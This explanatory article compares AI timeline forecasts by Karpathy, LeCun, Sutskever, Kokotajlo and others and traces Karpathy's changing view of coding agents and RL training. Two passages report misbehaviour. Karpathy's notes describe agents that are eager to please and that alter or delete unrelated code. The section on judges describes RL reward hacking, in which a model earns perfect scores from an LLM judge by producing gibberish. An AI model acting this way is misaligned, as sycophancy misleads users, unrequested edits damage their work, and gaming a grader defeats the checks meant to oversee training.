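# Longer-timeline and LLM-sceptical forecasts by former frontier-lab researchers

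## Who made the forecasts and what they predicted

Between 2024 and the end of 2026, several researchers who had worked at the same few AI companies published forecasts of when machines would do paid human work. Their dates differ by years, in some cases decades. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents that work like employees were about ten years away. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, had meanwhile told an audience in India that a machine surpassing people in every domain might not arrive in his lifetime, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

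All three men have worked at frontier labs, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the gap between forecasts. The gap partly reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from people using similar names for different things they are forecasting.

### The forecasters

Karpathy was an early research scientist at OpenAI, led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, and returned to OpenAI from 2023 to 2024. He then founded Eureka Labs, an AI education start-up. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, in May 2026 to work on the first stage of model training. He is therefore no longer outside the frontier labs, though he was when he made his ten-year forecast.

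LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He left Meta at the end of 2025 and is executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs.

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up. The company had raised $7 billion by August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that its first product might be close.

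Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both within 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

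Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays which argued that AI could reach human level by 2027. He has since run an investment fund.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

Much of the dispute concerns how developers build large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network, split into tokens, which are often parts of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token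 that actually came next. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens.

The network learns facts and grammar because they improve its predictions, without anyone programming them in. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, Karpathy distinguished two products of this stage. The first is knowledge, which he calls a hazy recollection of the internet because training compresses trillions of tokens into a far smaller set of weights. The second is a set of general procedures for spotting and continuing patterns, which lets a model handle a problem that a user has just typed in. The text of the current session works more like short-term memory, so a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is included in that text.

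A pretrained network only continues text. Developers make it useful with further training, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL is easiest when a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a test.

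Developers build an agent by running a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as "open this file", and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the job is finished or fails. Karpathy tried to build something like this at OpenAI years before language models were any good, with a system that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse. The attempt came far too early, because random clicking hardly ever earned a reward and so the system had almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model that can already work out roughly what a web page is for.

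A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so an agent corrected on Monday will repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless the correction is saved in notes that it rereads. Karpathy's ten-year forecast rested partly on this lack of continual learning, which was one of several shortcomings behind it.

### Medians and milestones

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and then reports one number, usually the median, which is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The modal year is the single most likely year, and it can fall well before the median. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later dates and "never". Her modal year is 2027, but her median falls in 2030, when the total probability passes 50%.

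In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers in early 2026 had compared its old modal year, 2027, with its newer medians and so exaggerated how far its forecasts had slipped. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

Some of these forecasts are not medians. Karpathy gave an intuition based on about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." Sutskever gave Patel a range in November 2025. LeCun gave no number, and "possibly not" in the lifetime of a 65-year-old man is compatible with a wide spread of dates.

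The forecasts differ even more in their milestones than in their statistics. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the least precisely defined milestone. Karpathy uses what he remembers as OpenAI's early definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most" such work, which is narrower in scope. Many people also exclude physical work without saying so. Karpathy calls that a major concession, because he guesses that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home.

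LeCun would rather drop the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, sorts competing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks counts. The paper finds no consensus and proposes judging AI by how fast it picks up new skills. The choice of standard affects timelines, because someone who applies this one could consistently say that the goal was a long way off even if a machine had passed every professional exam.

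Kokotajlo's group uses narrower milestones, most of them set inside an AI company:

- A *superhuman coder*, the term in *AI 2027*, does the coding work of the best engineers in AI research, only faster and in many cheap copies.
- An *Automated Coder*, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it, has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
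- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* has arrived when such a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. When the group writes "AGI", this is roughly what it means, so its AGI is close to what others call superintelligence.

For comparison, the table also includes a current lab researcher, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. He debated Kokotajlo in November 2026 on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

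| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What exactly | When expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI: models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | By 2027, which he called strikingly plausible | *Situational Awareness* |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI, in the sense of Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Median 2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that could stand in for a hired employee or intern | About a decade, so around 2035 | Patel |
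| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as people do and becomes superhuman | Five to 20 years, so 2030 to 2045 | Patel |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AGI, same sense as above | Median December 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| LeCun | February 2026 | A machine that surpasses human intelligence in all domains | "Possibly not" in his lifetime | dig.watch |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
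| Kokotajlo and co-authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |

The forecasts in the fourth column can't be ranked from optimist to pessimist because they are for different milestones. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an Automated Coder and December 2030 for AGI, a difference of about a year. The choice of milestone matters much more for Erdil. He gives roughly a 20% chance that AIs more competent than any human expert will emerge from an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same explosion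 above 50%. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference, though comparing "2027" with "2040" makes it look like one.

Karpathy's row is also easy to misread. The title of his interview puts AGI a decade away, but when Patel asked what would take ten years, Karpathy talked about agents good enough to replace an employee or intern. He expected machines to take over digital work first and physical work "some amount of time later". His preferred definition of AGI includes physical work, so AGI in that sense would presumably take more than a decade.

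### Later, by another route, or slow to matter

People who doubt the short forecasts tend to be called "sceptics", a label that covers three separate claims: that human-level AI will come later than the industry says, that language models will not lead to it, and that its effects will spread slowly. Some sceptics hold only one of these views, but LeCun holds all three, which may be one reason they are so often conflated.

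In 2025, Karpathy thought human-level AI was about a decade away. That is much later than Aschenbrenner's 2027, but close to the "five to 10 years" that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave for human-level AGI in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy did not think language models were a dead end, and he called the remaining problems tractable. Asked whether he expected more of the same kind of improvement and no giant paradigm shift, he answered "For the most part, yeah", although he had said earlier in the conversation that upheavals in the field are surprisingly regular.

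The claim that language models won't lead to superintelligence is about the route and sets no date. "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs," LeCun said in February 2026, as quoted in ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*. Sutskever takes a milder position. He thinks the field needs new research ideas and can't get there just by making current models bigger. His range nonetheless started at five years, or late 2030. The month he gave that range, Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", so two forecasters with quite different views of the route could have the same year in mind.

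Erdil comes closest to expecting slow effects from AI without expecting its capabilities to arrive late. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median forecast for full automation is 13 years later, though some of that gap may reflect doubt about what AI will be able to do as well as how fast people will adopt it. Karpathy separates capabilities from effects more clearly. When Patel asked him to suppose that true AGI already existed and could run as a million copies, Karpathy still expected "business as usual", with AI continuing the automation of the past few centuries. His view therefore doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

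Different events would refute each claim. If an agent built on a language model could do an ordinary office job in 2028, Karpathy's date would be wrong and LeCun's view of language models would be much harder to defend, but the economy might still grow at 2% a year. If a different kind of system could do the job first, in 2030, LeCun would be right about language models, but his timeline would be too long.

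## Karpathy on coding agents, and why he changed his mind

In October 2025 Karpathy predicted that agents able to replace an employee were about a decade away. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by February 2026 he was saying that coding agents worked. He then joined Anthropic to help use such agents in AI research. He gave up part of the argument behind his forecast, but kept more of it than the press coverage suggests.

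### The argument of October 2025

At the start of the interview, Karpathy told Patel that "the decade of agents" would be more accurate than the industry's slogan for 2025, the year of agents. He used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but he thought the slogan implied a standard they came nowhere near. His test was whether an agent could work like a hired employee or intern, so he asked Patel when he would prefer to give his staff's work to Claude or Codex. Karpathy thought they were obviously not ready, because the models lacked continual learning, weren't intelligent enough, coped poorly with anything other than text and couldn't operate a computer properly.

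Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on intuition rather than calculation. Later in the conversation, he said that watching others make predictions had taught him that "very reputable people keep getting this wrong". His estimate was therefore largely a correction for other people's optimism. He wanted people to have realistic expectations, partly because bad forecasts could lead to geopolitical mistakes.

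Another passage helps explain why he thought the correction should be so large. Patel asked whether the models of 2035 would still be transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Karpathy assumed that the field would change about as much in the next ten years as in the last ten. In 2015 most researchers used an older design suited to images, and nobody had yet invented the transformer. He had also looked at a longer period a few years earlier, when he rebuilt a network that LeCun designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Applying 33 years' worth of better algorithms to it halved the error rate. To get it lower still, he needed ten times as much training data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms had all mattered about equally and would all have to keep improving together. If that's right, a single new idea is unlikely to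 produce working agents early.

This is a sensible way to think about a field's future, but it doesn't produce a date, because Karpathy never estimated how much better agents had to get. Ten years of progress at the usual pace might be far more than they needed, or far less.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a long commentary on the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" for agents. He found it less odd as a forecast for full AGI, and wondered whether Karpathy's definition of an agent was so demanding that it amounted to AGI. His main objection was to the idea that 2025 to 2035 would resemble 2015 to 2025. He expected progress to accelerate because investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up work on AI. He also doubted that everything had to improve at once. He evidently thought that a lab could keep one ingredient of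 GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, unchanged, such as the network design, and still build a far better model by using modern methods and budgets for the rest.

He accepted that reputable people's specific predictions had often been wrong, but pointed out that AI as a whole had advanced much faster since 2018 than most people expected. That weakens Karpathy's inference. Missed deadlines are a reason to distrust enthusiasts who promise AGI in two years, but they don't show that ten years is a better guess than five.

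### What went wrong with nanochat

Karpathy's best evidence came from nanochat, which he had released four days before the interview came out. It is a small program that carries out every step of building a chatbot like ChatGPT. Its code is about 8,000 lines, mostly in Python, and took him a little more than a month to write. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that a user could train the model in four hours for about $100 by renting a machine with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The resulting model has around 561 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, and can just about hold a conversation. Karpathy wanted the code to be short and clean so that people could learn from it.

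Karpathy tried coding agents on nanochat and reported on X that they had been "net unhelpful". When Patel asked for an example, he described how nanochat synchronises its eight GPUs. Each GPU has its own copy of the model and uses different pieces of text to calculate gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust each weight. The GPUs have to combine their gradients before adjusting the weights, because otherwise the copies would diverge. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has a standard container for this called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), which starts exchanging gradients while the GPUs are still computing them. Karpathy didn't need DDP because he had written his own routine inside the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights. The agents kept pushing him to use DDP anyway.

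The agents also filled the code with try-catch statements, which tell a program what to do when something goes wrong. Commercial software needs many of these, but they are clutter in a teaching program whose author has deliberately made simplifying assumptions. The agents used deprecated interfaces too, which are old ways of calling a library that its maintainers advise against. Karpathy could fix these problems himself, but then the agents saved him no work. He preferred autocomplete, in which he went to the right place in the file, typed a few letters and let a model suggest the rest, because explaining the same thing to an agent in English took too much typing.

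Agents did help in a couple of places. They helped with the routine code for a report that the program generates, and with the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Karpathy wanted a faster tokeniser in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, and let a model write some of it. He felt safe because he already had tests and a Python version that he fully understood.

Karpathy thought the models had "too much memory" of how people usually do things. Pretraining exposes a model to a lot of code that uses DDP and very little that replaces it with a custom version, so DDP remains a likely continuation even when the code in front of the model plainly doesn't use it. Mowshowitz had also seen models make the same unwanted change over and over. He thought it was reasonable for a model to expect DDP, since almost nobody writes their own version, but it bothered him that telling the model about the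 exception didn't help. He also suspected that Karpathy had unusually high standards and worked on problems unusually hard for agents.

### From one program to a longer timeline

A month of irritation with a coding tool wouldn't normally affect anyone's forecast for AGI. It affected Karpathy's because of automated AI research, which is central to most stories about AI progressing very suddenly. In those stories, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up as a result. Patel observed that if agents were especially bad at this kind of programming, the speed-up might not come soon. Karpathy replied that Patel was getting at "why my timelines are a bit longer". His reasoning was roughly this:

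1. A sudden leap in AI would require agents to do much of the work of AI researchers.
2. That work involves writing code that nobody has written before.
3. Agents are bad at writing such code, and will take years to become good at it.
4. So there will be no sudden leap soon, and progress will continue at something like its usual pace.

Karpathy's experience with nanochat was supposed to support the third step. But Patel pointed out that the techniques in nanochat weren't new. RoPE embeddings, for example, are a published method for representing the position of each token in a text. He asked why a model would have trouble adding a technique from its training data. Karpathy answered that models had learned about such techniques, but hadn't fully learned how to fit them into his repository, which had its own style and assumptions.

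Ignoring a program's conventions is a different weakness from being unable to write original code. An agent that can't think of a new training method may be missing something fundamental, but one that knows the method and ignores the conventions of the program it is editing might only need to make better use of the text it has been given, which tends to improve from one model to the next. Karpathy's experience with nanochat was good evidence that agents ignored local conventions, but much weaker evidence about their ability to do original research.

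Karpathy had also already noticed improvement. When he had 20 minutes to spare, he would paste the whole repository into GPT-5 Pro, which he then preferred for hard questions, and the answers were often "surprisingly good" compared with a year earlier. Mowshowitz still gave the argument some weight. He thought a model that answers questions and helps with debugging could make researchers noticeably more productive, but that AI wouldn't start rapidly improving itself until models could write large blocks of code unaided.

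### The house party and the bubble

The day after the interview, Karpathy posted a long clarification on X. He wrote that his timelines were about five to ten times more pessimistic than those heard at a San Francisco AI house party, but still "quite optimistic" compared with those of a growing number of AI deniers and sceptics. Taken literally, this means the party guests expected AGI within one or two years. Mowshowitz did the same calculation and concluded that the parties must be crazy, because the people he followed mostly expected AGI in four to ten years. By that standard, Karpathy was at the cautious end of a fairly normal range.

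In another part of the post, which Newcomer quoted, Karpathy said he lived in an "intermediate world" where he wanted to collaborate with language models. He complained that the industry was living in a future where autonomous systems write all the code and "humans are useless". He also insisted that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

None of this did much to calm the coverage. On 20 October, Fortune's *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) presented the interview as good news for employees, under a headline about agents taking a decade "before they even work". That is an odd description of Karpathy's view, since he used two agents every day. The next day, Fortune's *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) quoted the head of a prediction-market company, who thought that if this interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would.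 Roytburg included Karpathy's remark about ten years being bullish, but also wrote that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least" a decade away, when a decade was his rough central guess.

John Coogan, a technology podcaster, joked that it was time to sell AI stocks and buy food, water, shelter and guns. Investors were apparently less worried, and Mowshowitz noted that Amazon's shares rose even while its cloud service was down. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that people opposed to hype were now the ones saying "AGI is one decade away". He doubted that a decade would be enough time to prepare.

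The forecasting company FutureSearch took more interest in the argument itself. It had contributed to the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, where it predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its fellow forecasters expected, partly because a lab earning good money from consumers might never devote most of its resources to agents for its own use. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, published after the interview, FutureSearch judged that Karpathy had given AI experts a better argument against short timelines than its own. It also noted that Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents that sped up its internal research, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as shopping features and a video app. FutureSearch counted this as light evidence for a slower takeoff. Even so, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch wrote that his personal timeline was closer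 to the house party's than to Karpathy's.

Willison thought that much of the disagreement came from the word "agent". The day before, he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, meaning models that run tools in a loop. He wrote that coding agents of that sort were "here already", but that agents that learn continually and replace people definitely weren't coming in 2025. Over the next few months, Karpathy changed his mind mainly about Willison's kind of agent.

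### From 20% to 80%

Karpathy estimated that in November 2025 he did about 80% of his coding by hand with autocomplete and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. On 26 December he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (Weichart, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he sensed that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the tools that had appeared over the past year. He would put a failure to get that boost down to his own lack of skill, whereas in October he had blamed the models.

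Karpathy described what had changed in notes he wrote in late January 2026, which form the basis of The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He now typed out what he wanted in words, a bit sheepishly, and called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming. He said Claude and Codex in particular had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, and that they would keep working on a problem long after a person would have given up. He thought agents helped him mainly by letting him take on projects that hadn't previously been worth the effort or that required knowledge he didn't have, rather than by making him faster.

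The same notes list many faults. The agents now rarely made simple syntax errors, but they made the conceptual mistakes of a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They didn't ask for clarification or object to bad ideas, and they were still too eager to please. They might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as Karpathy questioned it. In a passage that the forum user onurkanbkrc reposted, he added that agents sometimes changed or deleted code they didn't understand, even when it had nothing to do with the task. He had tried to stop this with a few simple written instructions, without success.

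Much of this list resembles what he said in the October interview. The agents still bloated his code and interfered with things he wanted left alone. In October he had found that cleaning up after them cancelled out the benefit, but in January he called them a "net huge improvement" even with all the corrections. The models had become so much more useful that he accepted their faults, provided that anyone working on code that mattered watched them "like a hawk".

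By late February he was putting it more strongly. In a post that Willison quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he attached "a number of asterisks". He stressed that the change had been sudden. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* described one example, a video analysis dashboard that he had asked an agent to build. He gave the instructions in plain English, and the agent delivered the finished software after 30 minutes, dealing with problems as it ran into them. Karpathy reckoned the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

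Karpathy's testimony is more useful than most because he is an expert programmer who had recently been unimpressed by agents. But he was comparing different kinds of projects. A dashboard is much closer to the routine code he already trusted agents with in October than to the "intellectually intense" code of nanochat. The 80% figure also measures how much of the work he gave to agents, and a programmer who switches to more suitable projects will give them more of it even if they haven't improved.

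Others noticed a similar change at about the same time. Willison dates the turning point to November 2025, and The Decoder mentioned engineers at OpenAI and Google with comparable experiences. The podcaster Rob Wiblin reviewed the wider evidence of acceleration in 2026 and found it impressive but less decisive than it first appeared, because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

### Autoresearch and the move to Anthropic

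Karpathy already had an explanation for why programming might improve before other work. In a November 2025 post, he argued that AI can be trained to do a task very well if it can practise it, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Programming often meets these conditions, but writing is much harder to score. In April 2026 he added that businesses pay well for coding tools, so labs put most of their effort into coding. He thought this was why the public and programmers had such different impressions of AI. OpenAI's free voice mode could get an easy question wrong in a viral video while the best coding model it sold spent an hour successfully reorganising an entire code base.

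In March 2026 he applied the same idea to research with autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent looks for better ways of training nanochat. The agent proposes improvements and tests them one at a time, running hundreds of experiments with only partial supervision. Nanochat is well suited to this because it is cheap to train. By the end of January, Karpathy could beat the combined score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 tests after about three hours of training that cost $73. Training GPT-2 had cost roughly $43,000.

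Other programmers soon borrowed the method. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, Shopify's 20-year-old software for turning templates into web pages. He wrote a file of instructions for the agent and a script that ran the tests and measured Liquid's speed. After two days and around 120 automated experiments, he had 93 sets of changes that together made Liquid 53% faster on the benchmark and cut its memory allocations by 61%. One change cut the time Liquid takes to read templates by about 12%. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid over the years without finding these improvements. Willison thought the 974 existing tests were essential, because without them the agent could easily have broken something without detecting it.

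Autoresearch bears more directly on Karpathy's October argument than a dashboard does. In it, agents worked on the program they had been bad at five months earlier, doing a small-scale version of what AI labs do. The work didn't require much originality, because a person had chosen the program and the goal, and the agent got a score after every attempt. A lot of research consists of this sort of patient tuning, so automating it would matter. But agents could excel at it and still be poor at deciding what to investigate. It is also unclear how many improvements found on a very small model would carry over to a large one.

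Karpathy said on the podcast *No Priors* in March that he had more or less stopped writing code by hand, according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He now worried about not using enough tokens, much as he had worried about leaving his GPUs idle when he was a doctoral student. He called this condition "AI psychosis".

When Karpathy joined Anthropic in May, he planned to build a new group that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research. 杨 (2026) reported the plan in July in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*, after Karpathy denied rumours that he had already left. Anthropic was by then relying heavily on its own models. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though the company acknowledged AI couldn't yet develop its own successor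 without people.

Karpathy probably wouldn't have taken this job if he believed that agents were no use for building new models. But the job also makes his later statements harder to rely on. When he wrote enthusiastically in June that working software now came "out on a tap", he was praising Claude Fable 5, his employer's model. His statements from December, January and February are better evidence because he made them before he joined.

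In a post in October 2026, a year after the interview, he divided the world's population into four groups by their experience of AI. By his rough estimates, about six billion people had hardly used a language model, another one or two billion occasionally used free versions, some 20 million did serious technical work with the best commercial models, and perhaps 5,000 had access to unreleased systems inside the labs. According to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, a Chinese report on the post, he said those 5,000 people see thousands of agents working together for weeks on enormous software projects, and finding security flaws that nobody knew about. He also recalled that less than a year earlier he had been typing code one character at a time.

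### Which parts of the argument survive

Karpathy gave up the claim that coding agents don't work. He also stopped acting as though agents were too weak to help with AI research, the third step in his argument and the one that had lengthened his timeline. He may still think agents are bad at truly original work, and autoresearch doesn't prove otherwise. But his forecast depended on the stronger claim that agents wouldn't help researchers enough to speed up progress, and he now has a job based on the opposite assumption.

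The sudden improvement in December also fits badly with his assumption of a steady pace. He could reply that he always expected occasional upheavals, but then he should be less confident that a problem will take the full ten years.

He still thought AI was extremely uneven. In 2026 he compared using a model to talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at the same time, in remarks quoted in The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy*. If he is right that models improve fastest where a computer can check the results, their success in programming is a poor guide to how soon they will manage work that is hard to score. He also didn't claim that agents had acquired continual learning, which he considered one of the main requirements for an artificial employee. Several of the faults in his January notes, such as not asking questions when confused, would be hard for an employer to tolerate in an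 intern.

He attached no new date to any of these remarks. 华尔街见闻's *Karpathy最新Agent观点* presents a talk that is almost certainly several years old as his latest opinion. In the talk he warns that agents are easy to demonstrate but take a decade to turn into products, so the report seems to show him repeating the old figure in mid-2026. He also says in it that people building agents probably don't need reinforcement learning and that the big labs have no lead in the field, neither of which he could sensibly have said in 2026.

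If Karpathy was already saying "a decade" years before 2025, and was still saying it that October, he wasn't predicting a particular year. The figure looks more like a rule of thumb, drawn from self-driving cars, for how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a dependable product. His change of mind about coding does little to undermine that rule for other kinds of work. But he also expected slow progress because agents couldn't help much with AI research, and that reason is now far weaker. Anyone who found it convincing in October 2025 should expect employee-like agents sooner than they did then.

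## The argument that current training does not learn as people do

Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents did not extend to his more technical complaint that the industry trains its models in a way that no person learns. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he called reinforcement learning terrible, but said that everything before it was much worse. Sutskever made a related complaint a month later. Richard Sutton, David Silver and Jerry Tworek have since started companies to try to build systems that learn differently. If these critics are right, today's methods lack something that more computing power alone won't supply. That wouldn't necessarily delay human-level AI, and several of them plainly don't think it will.

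### One score for a long attempt

Karpathy's example is a maths problem with a known answer. The model makes many attempts in parallel, each a long stretch of written reasoning with false starts and corrections. A program then compares the final answers with the correct one. Suppose there are 100 attempts and three get it right. Training raises the probability of every token in those three, which Karpathy called "sucking supervision through a straw". If one of them spent half its length on a mistaken approach before finding the right one, training reinforces the mistaken half as much as the rest.

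Information theory gives a way to measure the straw. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information, and a result that was easy to guess carries less. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. With p = 0.03 this comes to 0.15 + 0.04, or about 0.19 bits per attempt. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes a million tokens and gets back about 19 bits, as much as 19 coin tosses. Even an ideally difficult problem, which the model solves half the time, would yield only 100 bits. In pretraining, by contrast, every token brings a correction, and a single word to which the model gave a 25% chance carries two bits.

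This calculation puts an upper limit on how much information a model can get from the scores, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. Nineteen bits about which approaches solve a problem could be more useful than thousands of bits about the wording of a web page.

Karpathy's description also focuses on the successes, which makes RL sound worse than it is. Many current methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group. With three successes in 100 attempts, the average is 0.03, so each success counts as +0.97 and each failure as −0.03. Suppose a mistaken approach appears in one of the three successes and 60 of the 97 failures. Its total is 0.97 − 1.80 = −0.83, so training discourages it even though it appeared in a successful attempt.

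The main problem is that a useless step can coincide with success by chance. If a pointless detour appears in 30 of the failures and two of the three successes, its total is 1.94 − 0.90 = +1.04, so training encourages it. Even if the detour has no effect on the outcome, a coincidence at least that large will occur more than one time in five. With 300 successes, it would practically never happen. Outcome-based RL therefore works, but it needs a great many attempts to cancel out the noise.

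Sutskever described the same procedure in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, and pointed out that on a long task the model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution. He wants to add a value function, which estimates along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. A model that gives up on an approach after 1,000 steps could likewise learn right then not to start down that path. Patel objected that such an estimate might be hard to learn because there are so many possible lines of reasoning, a difficulty he recalled from the paper on R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Sutskever said this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

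But Sutskever also said that anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly. This matters for timelines because labs can compensate for a slow method by buying more computers. From what he had read on Twitter, labs were already using more computing power for RL than for pretraining.

Researchers have also found ways for models to learn more from each attempt. In October 2025 Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, described one in *On-Policy Distillation*. A student model makes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it, so longer attempts produce more feedback. But the method needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't improve the best one.

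*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues in January 2026, describes a way around this problem. The model makes an attempt and receives feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed. It then reassesses the same attempt with the feedback in view, and training moves its original probabilities towards the better-informed ones, token by token. On coding problems, this beat RL that used only the final score. Karpathy said that people who have solved a problem go back and work out which parts went well, and this method does something similar. The gap he complained of has therefore narrowed a good deal where feedback is informative, but the method has much less to learn from when the feedback is a bare "no" or arrives a year later.

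### Judges that reward nonsense

Another way to give a model more feedback during training is to grade each step of its work. Labs try to do this with a second language model, which reads a partial solution and rates the first model's progress. Karpathy thinks this works for perhaps 10 or 20 rounds of training but not for 100 or 1,000.

His reason is that the judge is itself a network with billions of weights, and some texts will get absurdly high scores from it. RL searches for high scores, so it eventually finds these texts. He recalled a training run in which the reward suddenly became perfect, as if the model being trained had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this had appeared in the judge's own training, and the judge gave the gibberish full marks.

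Engineers can add such examples to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge has different weaknesses. Karpathy guessed that repeating the process would make the weaknesses harder to find, but he wasn't sure, and he thought the field still needed other ideas.

Most office work has no answer key, so RL on it has to rely on judges. If those judges can't be trusted, RL will keep improving models at maths and programming but leave them mediocre at work that takes an expert to assess.

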